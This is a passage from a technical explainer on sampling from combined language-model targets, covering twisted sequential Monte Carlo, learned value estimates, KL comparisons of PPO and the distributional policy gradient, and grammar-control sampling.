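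Even a policy that finds some of the outputs on which the models agree may miss the rest. As with the earlier policy that always wrote B, the penalty for covering only part of the target is small. If the policy reproduces one of two groups of outputs that are equally likely under π* and never writes the other, KL(π‖π*) is only 0.69 nats, and its samples no longer reveal that it could improve.

### Estimating V directly

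Zhao and colleagues instead train a separate network to estimate the value of each prefix, then use it to guide sampling. Their method is called twisted sequential Monte Carlo. A *twist* is a score for a partial output, and the ideal twist is the average of the final factor over the ways the reference might finish that output. When that factor is q(y), the ideal twist is q(h)V(h). Since q(h) comes from the judge, the network only has to learn V.

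If V were perfect, the sampler could apply the optimal next-token rule directly and would need only one particle. An imperfect V still lets it remove hopeless particles before the models' probabilities noticeably diverge.

Zhao and colleagues train their twists by comparing prefixes from approximate samples of the target with prefixes from the distribution that the current twists imply. Training raises the twist for the first set of prefixes and lowers it for the second. It minimizes KL(target‖model) at every prefix length, which strongly penalizes the model for missing part of the target.

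They tested this on a 33-million-parameter story model, looking for stories that a classifier judged at least 99% likely to be toxic. Finding these by filtering the model's ordinary outputs could take hundreds of thousands of samples, and reweighting ordinary samples generally found none. With learned twists, they could sample almost exactly from the target. Using the twists to choose each token required orders of magnitude fewer particles than using them only to weight and resample the model's ordinary choices.

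They also compared twists with training a policy by PPO, which minimizes KL(π‖target), or by the distributional policy gradient, which minimizes KL(target‖π). Each cell lists these two divergences in that order, in nats, and lower values are better.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
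| Tokens chosen with learned twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |

The last task is the most similar to the product target, because its final factor is also a language model's probability. The model had to write 15 tokens that would make a given ten-token ending likely. PPO covered the target worst, but the other two methods had the advantage of training on exact samples from the target, which would rarely be available for a product over long outputs.

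The later paper on undesirable outputs uses a modified version of this training, in which a second model learns to find low-reward outputs so that the main policy can learn to avoid them. In a small test with two-token outputs, ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs but then stalled, while training with the second model kept reducing it. A developer could instead train such a model to find rare outputs on which the judge and the reference agree.

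Simple rules can sometimes replace a learned estimate. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, wanted small models to use particular grammar in conversation, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". Their program favored partial sentences with promising words, then checked the grammar of the finished text. This raised a half-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58% to 98%. A rule that predicts whether two language models will agree over the next hundred tokens is much harder to write.

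Estimating V by sampling continuations is also unreliable for long outputs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that when the two models are identical, the correct next-token rule is the low-temperature rule times a factor that accounts for future continuations. It estimates this factor from a few sampled continuations. Talwar and colleagues note that the likelihoods of these samples can differ by hundreds of nats. When they do, the average depends almost entirely on the most likely sample.

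Errors in V do less damage in a sampler that uses importance weights than in one that relies on the estimate alone. If the estimate of V after A were ten times too high in the earlier example, choosing tokens by the optimal rule would produce A 31% of the time instead of 4%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo would also extend too many particles with A, but its final weights use the true p(y)q(y), so with enough particles A's share would return to 4%.
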